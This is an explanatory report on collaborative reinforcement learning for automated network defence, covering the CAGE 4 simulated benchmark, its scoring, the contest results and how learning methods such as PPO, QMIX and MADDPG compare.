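# Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Automated Network Defence

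## What is automated network defence, and how can agents learn it?

Automated network defence is the use of software to respond to intrusions in a computer network, for example by inspecting a suspect machine or by wiping it and starting it afresh. Organisations already use simple forms of it. Researchers want to build a more ambitious form, autonomous cyber defence, in which software both chooses and carries out the response without a person approving each step. Their main method is reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Collaborative reinforcement learning, which most papers call multi-agent reinforcement learning, trains a team of these programs, called agents, together. Each agent guards one part of the network, and all of them work to increase one shared score.

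The field is still at the research stage. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) report in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can let an agent practise on live intrusions in a working company network.

### What happens after an alert

Defending a network against an intruder who has already got in involves detection and response. An intrusion detection system compares network activity with the signatures of known attacks, or with a baseline of normal behaviour, and raises an alert when something matches a signature or departs from the baseline (Landolt, Würsch and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity*). An alert is weak evidence of an attack, because most alerts in a security operations centre, where an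 organisation's analysts monitor its network, are noise. The agents in this literature take the alerts as given and learn how to respond to them.

The table lists a defender's main actions and the number of time steps each takes in CAGE 4, the simulated company network used in most multi-agent research. The durations come from *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026).

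| Response | What it does | What it costs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Inspects a host (one machine on the network) for traces of an intruder | Time, in which an intruder can move on | 2 |
| Remove | Stops a suspicious process | Possible loss of a legitimate program; other footholds on the host survive | 3 |
| Restore | Resets the host to a clean state | The host is offline meanwhile | 5 |
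| Block traffic | Closes a path between two zones of the network | Users lose every service that runs over that path | 1 |
| Deploy decoy | Sets up a fake service that only an intruder has reason to touch | Time | 2 |

Rice and colleagues point out that a response has drawbacks whether or not the host was compromised. According to Silva, resetting a machine in practice puts it out of action for several minutes. An analyst also has to spend time reviewing a needless reset. Firewall changes are quick to make but usually need approval and leave an audit trail. A defender who restores every machine at the slightest sign of trouble will keep intruders out but make the network frustrating to use.

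Much incident response is already automatic. A playbook is a fixed procedure that security software runs when a given alert fires, and some playbooks isolate or reset a machine without human involvement. The person who wrote the playbook chose the response in advance, whereas an autonomous defender chooses it at the time. The same alert might therefore lead to Analyse when the network has been quiet, but to Restore an hour after three neighbouring hosts raised alerts. The distinction is not sharp, because a playbook with enough conditions becomes a rule-based defender, which picks among handwritten responses according to the situation.

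### Why defenders want to respond faster

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which an AI model plans and runs an attack by itself. Their developers built them for red teaming, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The NCSC says that, compared with a human attacker who lacks such tools, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

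Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems. Johnson also relays a case from an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker asked an AI model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, with hardly any further instruction. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send unauthorised commands to a database. If analysts need an hour or two to work through a queue of alerts, an attack that fast can be over before anyone looks at it.

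All this is a better argument for faster defence than for learned defenders. The NCSC officials wrote that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. They also called the frameworks noisy and so easy to detect, at least until somebody builds a stealthier one. When detection is easy and the attack takes minutes, the slow part is the human decision between detection and response. Automation could shorten that delay, but a playbook could do this without a learned agent.

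Two months earlier, Dave Chismon, who co-wrote the post with two others, had argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) that defenders cannot simply use agents as attackers do. The article starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are technical and the defender's political. An automated tool can check whether an exploit works, but defence often has no such clear test of success. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the connection that staff use from home. As Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between such an outage and an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Chismon thought nobody should rely on agentic defence yet.

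The argument applies to all AI agents, but the lack of a criterion for success is especially a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs success defined as a number before training can begin.

### Learning from a score

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a guide that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, describes how researchers usually turn network defence into a learning problem. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a single number that may be negative. The state is the true condition of the whole network, including where the intruder is. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed, and is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, often after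 a fixed number of steps.

The score, or return, is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Silva, for instance, uses γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 1, rewards count the same no matter when they arrive.

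Simulators label agents by colour, a convention taken from military exercises. Blue agents defend the network, red agents attack it, and green agents represent ordinary users who read mail and open files. The learner treats everything that is not blue as part of the environment. Red agents mostly follow a fixed script. Green agents matter because, in a network without users, a blue agent can cut off all traffic without penalty.

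A small example shows how a score affects a defender's behaviour. The network has one host, and an episode lasts five steps, without discounting. The defender receives −2 for each step that ends with the host compromised, −1 for a Restore and +0.1 for doing nothing, which Hicks and colleagues give as typical rewards. The attack succeeds once, in step 2, and a Restore clears the host in the same step that the defender uses it.

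| Defender's behaviour | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | +0.1 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −7.5 |
| One Restore, in step 3 | +0.1 | −1.9 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.6 |
| Restore at every step | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| One Restore, in step 1 | −1 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −8.6 |

The −1.9 is the sum of +0.1 for doing nothing and −2 for a compromised host. Restoring all the time scores better than never acting, though the host does no useful work. A single Restore just after the attack scores better than both, and each further step of delay would lower the score by another two points. The defender who restored once on a false alarm and then did nothing got the lowest of these scores.

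A learning agent starts without this knowledge. It takes more or less random actions at first and plays many episodes. After each batch, the learning method raises the probability of actions that led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Hicks and colleagues consider it a distinctive strength that the agent can find a strategy without human knowledge of how to defend. However, the agent learns only the policy, and people still write the simulator, the list of actions and the rewards. Hicks and colleagues consider this formulation, more than the choice of learning algorithm, to be the field's main bottleneck.

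The table also does not show the hardest part of the job, which is that the defender does not know when the attack succeeds. Suppose that after an alert in step 3 the chance of a compromise is p, and that no further attack will come. Restoring at once and then doing nothing earns −0.8 over the three remaining steps. Doing nothing to the end earns −5.7 if the host is compromised and +0.3 if it is clean, or 0.3 − 6p on average. Restoring is therefore better on average once p exceeds about 18%. In step 5 the same calculation gives a threshold of 55%, because only one step of damage is left to prevent.

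That shift happens because the game ends after step 5, whereas a real network keeps running. Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed-length episodes bias agents towards short-term wins in this way.

### From one agent to a team

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) presents the formal models behind this research in order, each building on earlier ones. The simplest is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Many authors also include the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state and action, not on how the network reached that state. In a plain MDP the agent knows the state, which for a network defender would mean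 knowing exactly which hosts the intruder holds.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the assumption that the agent can see the full state. It adds a set of possible observations Ω and a function O(o | s, a), the probability of receiving observation o when the agent has taken action a and the network is in state s. In many simulators, the observation is little more than one bit per host, which records whether a detector has flagged it. A zero may mean a clean host or a missed intruder. Because a single observation doesn't determine the state, earlier observations provide useful information, and a policy with memory can do better than one without.

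With several agents the model becomes a Markov game. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do together. Give each agent only a partial view, and give all of them the same reward at every step, and the result is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its parts are

- n agents and one set of states S;
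- for each agent i, its own actions Aᵢ and its own observations Ωᵢ;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) over the actions of the whole team;
- an observation function O, which gives the probability of what each agent observes;
- a single reward function R, which all n agents share.

A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that together maximise the expected score, where each policy may use only what its own agent has observed. The attacker is not on the list because, as long as red follows a fixed script, its moves are part of the probabilities in P. Palmer and colleagues consider the Dec-POMDP suitable for decentralised defence in which the defenders' objectives match perfectly. A single organisation guarding its own network comes fairly close to meeting this condition.

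The reason to use a team of agents rather than one is network size. A central agent that received every alert could in principle do whatever a team does, but *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali et al., 2025) identifies scalability in large enterprise networks as a significant limit of the single-agent approach. By Silva's count, each of the five blue agents in CAGE 4 chooses from at most 242 actions. A central agent choosing for all five areas at once would face up to 242⁵ combinations, around 830 billion. It could instead act in one area per step, which would reduce the list to about 1,200 actions, but the other four areas would have to wait.

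Local agents also need only local information. An agent that watches one subnet (a segment of the network) can respond to an alert there without waiting for an answer from a central point, and it can carry on if an intruder or a fault cuts the link. A team also avoids the single point of failure that a central defender creates, because the other agents keep running when one goes down. This offers less protection if all the agents run copies of one policy, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

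However, a team is harder to train, because the shared reward doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. Suppose the five-step example also has a second host, which nobody attacks, and a second agent to guard it, and both agents receive the sum of the rewards. In one episode, the first agent correctly restores its host in step 3, while the second pointlessly restores a clean host at every step, and the team scores −2.6 − 5 = −7.6. In another, both agents do nothing, and the team scores −7.5 + 0.5 = −7. The team therefore scores worse in the episode where the first agent acted correctly. Over enough episodes, the effect of the second agent's mistakes averages out and the value of the timely Restore becomes clear, but each additional teammate adds more of this noise, so the number of episodes needed tends to grow.

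An agent's teammates are also learning, and because they are part of its environment, that environment changes whenever they update their policies. Landolt and colleagues, among others, call this problem non-stationarity. For example, an agent may learn to leave a connection open because its neighbour reliably removes any threat that comes through. If the neighbour's policy changes and it stops doing so, leaving the connection open is no longer a good choice.

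Each agent's partial view of the network makes this worse. When an intruder moves from one subnet to another, the two agents defending them each see only part of the evidence, which may not look alarming by itself. Landolt and colleagues list information exchange between agents as an advantage of the multi-agent approach, but the agents have to learn what is worth sharing, which adds another possible source of error.

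It is hard to tell without testing whether the gain in scale outweighs the extra difficulty. Kiely and colleagues noted that multi-agent defenders are costly to develop and that researchers had few environments for testing them against an adversary. They presented CAGE 4 as one such environment.

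## What does the main benchmark ask of a team, and who did best?

CAGE 4 is the fourth Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation contest, a public series for software that defends networks. The organiser is a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defence research. All the contests run on CybORG, an open-source network simulator. In the first two, which opened in August 2021 and April 2022, entrants trained a single agent to defend a small company network. In the third, which opened in September 2022, they trained a team of agents to protect a network of drones (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023).

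CAGE 4 ran from 20 February to 10 May 2024. The organisers hoped that putting the security details inside a simulator would attract AI experts from other fields, according to the *Call for Submissions* from DSTG, Australia's defence research agency.

### The network and its defenders

In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a military base coordinates drone patrols that a hostile state is trying to disrupt. The scenario's four networks connect through the internet.

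| Network | Zones | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed network A | Restricted Zone A, Operational Zone A | One agent per zone |
| Deployed network B | Restricted Zone B, Operational Zone B | One agent per zone |
| Headquarters | Public access, administration, office | One agent for all three |
| Contractor | Drone control | None |

Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the simulator draws new numbers for every episode. The seven defended zones can therefore hold between 28 and 112 machines in total. The services on each machine also vary, so an agent gains little by memorising one layout.

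An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases in a fixed order. No mission has priority in Phase 1. Missions in deployed network A have priority in Phase 2A, and those in network B have priority in Phase 2B. Each phase has its own list of permitted connections. For instance, Operational Zone A may exchange traffic only with Restricted Zone A in Phase 1, and with no other zone in Phase 2A. Restricted Zone A may reach only headquarters during Phase 2A.

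An agent observes very little of this. Its observation starts with one number for the phase. For each subnet it guards, it then gets 27 bits about connections and 32 about alerts. Nine of the connection bits identify the subnet, nine show which of the nine subnets (the internet counts as one) its firewall blocks, and nine show which it should block. Each of 16 possible machines has two alert bits, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. The last 32 bits are messages, eight from each of the four teammates. The total is 1 + 27 + 32 + 32 = 92 numbers for most agents and 210 for the headquarters agent, which has three subnets. *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, by Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, reports the same sizes.

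Two zeros in a machine's place may mean that the machine is quiet or doesn't exist in this episode. Rice and colleagues note that an alert also disappears from the observation after one step, so an agent without a memory then has no record of it. The eight message bits have no preset meaning, so entrants decide what their agents send. Messages get through even where the firewall blocks other traffic.

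Monitoring runs automatically. An agent chooses its other actions one at a time. It cannot cancel an action once chosen, and must wait for it to end before starting another. During the five steps of a Restore, the headquarters agent cannot act in its other two zones.

### The attacker and the users

The attacker starts on a random machine in the contractor network, and the defenders can never remove that foothold. Each zone has at most one red agent, which can hold several machines. TTCP evaluates every entry against the same scripted attacker, a finite-state machine. For each machine it has found, the script records one of four states: known, scanned, user access or root access (full control). It picks a machine at random, then picks an action with probabilities that depend on that machine's state.

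The table combines the probabilities that Rice and colleagues extracted from the code with the durations in TTCP's rules. It applies once the attacker has searched the machine's subnet. Before that, a quarter or half of the attacker's choices are searches for more machines.

| State of the machine | Next action | Probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Quick scan of its services (75% chance of an alert) | 50% | 1 |
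| Known | Stealthy scan of its services (25% chance of an alert) | 50% | 3 |
| Scanned | Exploit a service to gain user access | 75% | 4 |
| Scanned | Check whether the machine is running a decoy | 25% | 2 |
| User access | Escalate to root access | 100% | 2 |
| Root access | Impact: stop a service | 50% | 2 |
| Root access | Degrade: make users' work fail more often | 50% | 2 |

The green agents, or users, do local work, contact a service or sleep. Local work and service access each carry a 1% chance of a false alert, so 70 active users produce about seven false alerts every ten steps. Users can also create a new red agent inside a zone by opening a phishing email during local work or by contacting a service that the attacker has compromised. Blocking the path from the contractor network is therefore not enough to keep the attacker out of a zone.

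### How a team loses points

The team starts at zero and can only lose points. It loses them when a user cannot do local work, when a user cannot reach a service, and when the attacker carries out Impact or a user contacts a compromised service. The table lists the penalties in that order.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
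| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | **10 / 0 / 10** | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | **10 / 0 / 10** |

The simulator also charges a point for every Restore, which these published penalties omit.

Suppose the attacker targets Operational Zone A in Phase 1. It cannot get there directly from the contractor network, but it can reach Restricted Zone A. It searches that zone (one step), runs a quick scan on a server (one step), exploits a service (four steps) and escalates to root (two steps). From that server it repeats these four moves against a machine in Operational Zone A. The route takes at least 16 steps, and usually many more, because exploits can fail and the script keeps switching between machines.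 A phishing email in Operational Zone A would let the attacker skip the first half of the route.

At this point the team loses one point for each Impact, but it loses ten if the attacker is still there when Phase 2A begins. An attacker that only chose at random between Impact and Degrade on that machine would complete an Impact every four steps on average, so the team would lose about 100 points over 40 steps. It would lose more when Degrade caused users' work to fail.

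The defenders can break this chain in several places, but some options lose far more points than others. Blocking contractor traffic into Restricted Zone A during Phase 1 would stop the first move, but users have a right to that connection, and the team loses points for each failed attempt. Restoring the machine in Operational Zone A takes it offline for five steps. The lost local work subtracts at most five points in Phase 1 and up to 50 in Phase 2A. Even in Phase 2A, the Restore would make up for that loss within about 20 steps if the attacker would otherwise have stayed. Cleaning the zone before the phase changes still loses far fewer points.

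Blocking traffic between the two zones at the start of Phase 2A, on the other hand, has almost no downside. Users attempt only the connections on the permitted list, which no longer includes this one. The block takes the defender one step and closes the attacker's way in.

### The contest

TTCP ran each entry for 100 randomised episodes and ranked the entries by mean score. Rice and colleagues report 14 entries on the final leaderboard. The winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. KEEP, a learned defender that represents the network as a graph, came fifth with −193.68. Its developers, King, Bowman and Huang, state in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) that it was the best entry that did not rely on handwritten rules, so the four entries above it were all rule-based.

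The winner's score averages less than a quarter of a point per step, or roughly one failed ordinary task every four or five steps in a network with dozens of users.

Silva quotes the organisers' scores of −113 ± 35 for the best rule-based entry and −193 ± 84 for the best learned one, which agree with the leaderboard. The organisers did not say what the ± means, but it is probably the standard deviation across episodes, since Rice and colleagues measured spreads of 49 to 83 points when they reran KEEP. If so, the 80-point gap is almost nine times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes. If the runner-up's scores varied as much as the winner's, the gap between first and second place is only about one standard error, so their order means little.

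The field was small, however. The organisers published a ± value for the best agent from each of the top four teams, and KEEP is one of those agents, so the four entries that beat it came from at most three teams.

### What the handwritten rules contained

According to Silva, the organisers' main finding was that carefully engineered rules outperformed the learned teams. Silva also reports that these rules contained knowledge about how to handle valid actions, filter alerts, control traffic by phase and choose when to use Restore or Remove. Teams trained on the score alone did not reliably learn to do these things.

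Handling valid actions means not wasting turns. Each subnet has up to 16 possible machines but often far fewer real ones, so an untrained agent sends many of its actions to machines that don't exist. It also sends actions while it is still busy. A programmer can exclude both kinds of invalid action in a few lines of code.

A defender has to remember alerts as well as filter them. The winning team's defender kept each suspicious machine flagged until it had used Restore or Remove on it. Such a list is useful but unreliable. When Rice and colleagues kept a similar one on a network defended by KEEP and a supervisory rule, flagged machines had an intruder 28.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for all the machines the agents protected. The list also missed almost half of the cases where an intruder was present. A defender that restored every flagged machine would mostly restore machines that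 had no intruder, so the rules also had to be selective.

Controlling traffic by phase is the block described above, which closes forbidden connections without disrupting users. A person can see immediately from the rulebook that this is possible, but a learning agent has to discover it from a score that five agents share, and discounting shrinks any benefit that comes much later.

But writing rules by hand doesn't guarantee a good defender. Silva tested a simple rule-based defender that restored a machine whenever a malicious-process alert appeared. It averaged about −8,124, worse than the average of about −6,792 for a team that did nothing. The winning entries did well because their programmers understood the scenario in detail. That knowledge helps in a contest with a published rulebook and a fixed attacker, but it may help less elsewhere.

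The result also reflects what teams could build in less than twelve weeks, between the release of the simulator and the deadline. The learned defenders have improved since then.

### Has a learned team caught up?

The closest is H-MARL Expert, from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025). It splits the job into sub-tasks under a master policy, and its reported score of −129.53 would have placed third in the contest. Two other learned defenders followed in 2026: ACDZero, which searches through possible future moves before acting, and HC-MARL, which arranges its agents in levels. The table uses the scores that Rice and colleagues collected in November 2026.

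| Defender | Published | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | May 2024 | Rule-based | −113.81 |
| Contest runner-up | May 2024 | Rule-based | −118.46 |
| H-MARL Expert | 2025 | Learned sub-policies | −129.53 |
| HC-MARL, two levels | 2026 | Learned, with seven agents | −131.6 |
| HC-MARL, three levels | 2026 | Learned, with seven agents | −146.2 |
| ACDZero | January 2026 | Learned, with search | −150.03 |
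| H-MARL Meta | 2025 | Learned sub-policies and master | −181.62 |
| KEEP | May 2024 | Learned | −193.68 |

None of these learned defenders has beaten the rule-based winner. H-MARL Expert came within 16 points, closing about four fifths of the gap that KEEP had left. The remaining gap is probably not due to chance. When Rice and colleagues reran H-MARL Expert with four different random seeds, they got a mean of −131.34 and a 95% interval from −140.61 to −122.08, which excludes the winner's score. HC-MARL's result is harder to compare because its developers used seven defenders, while the contest allows five.

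Much of the improvement also seems to come from knowledge that people put in. H-MARL Meta, which learns its master policy too, scored 52 points worse than H-MARL Expert. HC-MARL's score fell to −388.5 without the filter that restricts its agents' choices according to signs of compromise. The teams that Rigoni and colleagues trained with several standard learning methods also fell short of the top contest entries.

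Researchers cannot yet rerun the four entries that beat KEEP, because none came with public code. They therefore compare new defenders mainly with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two that they can run.

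## Which learning methods work for a team of defenders?

KEEP and ACDZero, two of the strongest learned defenders on CAGE 4, both build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small, bounded steps. PPO's inventors designed it for a single learner. Training a team adds the two difficulties discussed earlier, non-stationarity and credit assignment (working out which agent earned a shared reward). Methods for teams differ mainly in how they handle these difficulties.

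### Two agents and one link

Suppose an intruder is using a link between two zones, and an agent at each end can filter only the traffic that arrives there. If both agents block, they cut the intruder off. If only one blocks, users lose their service because replies no longer arrive, but the intruder can still send commands in the other direction. The table gives the reward that both agents receive.

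| | Partner blocks | Partner does not block |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent blocks** | 8 | −12 |
| **Agent does not block** | −12 | 0 |

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, use the same rewards in a slightly larger game with three actions per agent.

The best outcome is for both agents to block, but whether an agent should block depends on how likely it thinks its partner is to block. If the partner blocks with probability q, blocking earns 8q − 12(1 − q) = 20q − 12 on average, and not blocking earns −12q. Blocking is better only when q is above 37.5%.

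That threshold is hard to reach early in training. Agents in CAGE 4 have more than 80 actions each, so one that picks at random would block a particular link about 1% of the time. Each agent therefore learns not to block, which makes blocking even less worthwhile for the other. The team settles on a reward of 0, and neither agent can do better by changing alone. Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, call this relative overgeneralisation. The example also illustrates non-stationarity, because the agent's best choice would flip if its partner's rate of blocking rose from 30% to 40%, even though the network had not changed.

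Exploration makes it harder for agents to learn what their teammates normally do. If each of five agents tries a random action 10% of the time, at least one of them does so on about 41% of steps (1 − 0.9⁵).

Credit assignment is a problem here too. When one agent blocks alone, both receive −12, which doesn't show which of them should change its action. One remedy is a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received without the agent's contribution. If "do not block" is the default action, the agent that blocked alone gets −12 − 0 = −12 and its partner gets 0. When both block, each gets 8 − (−12) = 20. This separates the two agents' contributions, but Mavroudis and colleagues point out that in cyber defence it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise without rerunning the episode.

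### Independent and multi-agent PPO

PPO trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic predicts the score still to come, and so provides a standard for judging the actor's choices. An action's advantage is how much better things went than the critic predicted. In Silva's version, the calculation starts from the surprise at each step t:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(next step) − V(this step)

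Here r is the reward and V is the critic's prediction. The advantage is the sum of the current and later surprises, with each weighted 0.99 × 0.95 times as much as the one before. A surprise ten steps after an action therefore still counts about 54% as much as an immediate one, which matters when a Restore takes five steps to finish.

The actor then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

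min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. Suppose the old policy chose Restore 10% of the time in some situation, and it turned out well. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 12%, and any further increase brings no gain. If Restore turned out badly, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 8%. The next batch of episodes starts from the new probability. For a team, these small steps have the useful side effect that teammates change gradually.

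In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs this procedure separately and treats its teammates as part of the network. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that the five agents in KEEP's contest entry each learned a separate policy in this way. Agents with the same observations and actions can also share one policy. Mavroudis and colleagues note that sharing gives the policy more data to learn from but makes the agents behave alike, which is a drawback when they need different roles.

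Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) has a separate actor for each agent but a shared critic, which takes every agent's observations as input. The critic is used only during training, so the trained agents still act on their own observations. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

Suppose an intruder overruns headquarters while the agent in Operational Zone A makes a timely Restore. A critic that receives observations only from Zone A does not predict the team's losses, so they count against the Restore. A shared critic also receives the alerts from headquarters, so its prediction already includes those losses. It cannot help with the link, however, because its input does not include the action the partner is about to take. An agent that blocks alone still gets −12, measured against the same prediction. Mavroudis and colleagues likewise say that MAPPO has no mechanism aimed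 directly at coordination or credit assignment. They also warn that agents can rely too heavily on the critic and then generalise badly, and they suggest adding noise to its input.

Silva compared IPPO and MAPPO on CAGE 4 after only 200 training episodes, so the results show how quickly the methods start to learn rather than how well they eventually perform. IPPO averaged −4,254 over three runs, while MAPPO scored −3,937 in a single run. A version of MAPPO that processes the network as a graph averaged −3,979 over three runs. The shared critic therefore improved scores by about 7%, but all these teams were still thousands of points short of a good defender.

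### QMIX and MADDPG

PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. *QMIX* (2018) introduced the QMIX method, in which each agent instead estimates the value of every action available to it. During training, a mixing network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into a single team value, Q_tot, and is trained to match Q_tot to the rewards that follow.

The mixing must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. In symbols, ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i, which QMIX guarantees by keeping the mixing network's weights at zero or above. Each agent can then pick the action with the highest Qᵢ, and the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot. A central agent would instead have to compare a huge number of action combinations.

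Monotonic mixing cannot reproduce the rewards in the link example. If an agent's value for blocking is at least as high as its value for not blocking, Q_tot cannot fall when the agent switches to blocking, whatever its partner does. But if the partner does not block, that switch lowers the reward from 0 to −12. If the agent's value for not blocking is higher, Q_tot cannot fall when the agent switches to not blocking, but the reward falls from 8 to −12 if the partner blocks. The same conflict arises whenever an agent's best action depends on what another agent does in the same step.

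QMIX can choose the right actions even when its fit is poor, as *MAVEN* (2019) points out. If the agents have tried all four combinations equally often, the closest monotonic fit assigns 8 to both agents blocking and −8 to every other combination, so QMIX picks the right pair. But combinations that the agents tried more often have more influence on the fit. If each agent independently blocks less than about 32% of the time, the closest fit favours not blocking. This threshold is only slightly lower than the 37.5% for agents that learn separately. Rashid and colleagues propose weighting errors on the best combination more heavily than errors on the rest, and prove that the fit then ranks the best combination highest, provided the weight on the others is small enough.

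How much this matters depends on how often defenders need to coordinate within a single step. In CAGE 4 one agent can close a forbidden connection by itself, so the conflict may be rare. An early study is consistent with this. In *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023) built what they believed was the first cooperative training environment for company network defence. Two agents guarded nine machines in two subnets against three types of attacker, which spied, altered files or overloaded machines. Each type was tested with and without decoys, making six scenarios. QMIX scored better in four, and independent Q-learning, its counterpart without a mixing network, scored better in the other two. With decoys, the average gap was 0.2%.

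Both methods beat a handwritten defender in every scenario, even though that defender received exact information about malicious processes. The handwritten defender was simple, however, and needed two turns to find and restore a machine. Wiebe and colleagues say the two learned teams scored similarly because the task needed no explicit coordination and agents in separate subnets had little effect on each other.

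The last of the four methods is multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). Each agent has its own critic, which receives all the agents' observations and actions during training. This critic could learn the four rewards in the link example exactly. But each actor still adapts to its partner's current behaviour, so the pair can settle on not blocking.

| Method | What each agent learns | What agents share in training | Reuses old experience |
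|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Action probabilities | Nothing but the reward | No |
| MAPPO | Action probabilities | One critic | No |
| QMIX | Values of its actions | A mixing network | Yes |
| MADDPG | One chosen action per situation | Information for separate critics | Yes |

Reusing old experience saves simulator time, because an agent can learn from the same step more than once. The drawback in a team is that old records show how teammates used to behave.

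### Comparing the methods on CAGE 4

In January 2026, Rigoni and colleagues published the broadest comparison. They trained all four methods on CAGE 4 with 500-step episodes and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds. One training run took about 30 hours on a laptop processor, most of it spent running the simulator.

The two PPO methods did best throughout. MAPPO did better at first, as in Silva's short runs, but IPPO caught up and finished slightly ahead. QMIX barely learned. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that PPO explores better because its policies are random by design, and that outdated experience hinders QMIX and MADDPG.

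They also tried a series of additions, each meant to fix a known weakness:

| Addition | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers, which give an agent a memory | IPPO, MAPPO, QMIX | Slightly worse |
| Messages to teammates, in three versions | IPPO, MAPPO | No lasting gain; the shortest version did worse |
| A shared state about 20% smaller, without repeated information | MAPPO | No gain |
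| Random choices weighted towards promising actions | QMIX | Small gain, still behind PPO |
| Rewards for each agent's own zone, alone or mixed with the team's | IPPO | Much worse |
| A bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations | IPPO | No gain |

The result for memory is surprising, given how quickly alerts in CAGE 4 disappear. The researchers say details of their implementation may explain it. The result is therefore weak evidence against memory in general, particularly as the contest winner kept track of suspicious machines.

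One version of the messages used all eight available bits to state the sender's intended action. Another used four bits for a count of infected processes and four for a count of suspicious events. The shortest used two bits to signal malicious activity. The two longer versions helped early in training, but the advantage did not last.

In the reward experiment, Rigoni and colleagues tested the most obvious answer to credit assignment, which is to reward each agent for what happens in its own zone. They split the team's reward among the agents without changing the total. They also tried a hybrid that added a share of the team's reward in proportion to the number of zones an agent guards. Mavroudis and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with local rewards that complement the team's objective without overshadowing it. But in the experiment, agents trained with either the split or the hybrid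 reward learned more slowly than agents trained with the plain shared reward, and performed much worse by the end.

Rigoni and colleagues suspect that agents with few responsibilities received too little feedback to learn from. Another possible reason is that an agent rewarded only for its own zone gains nothing by stopping an intruder from moving into a neighbouring zone. The shared reward is noisy, but it includes the benefit to the neighbouring zone.

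### What the trained agents did

To see what the agents had learned, Rigoni and colleagues recorded which action they chose most often at each stage of an attack, from a machine the attacker had only discovered to one it fully controlled. They masked the Sleep action to make the pattern easier to see. In the early stages, the agents mostly analysed machines or set up decoys. Once the attacker had user or root access, the agents tended to take stronger action.

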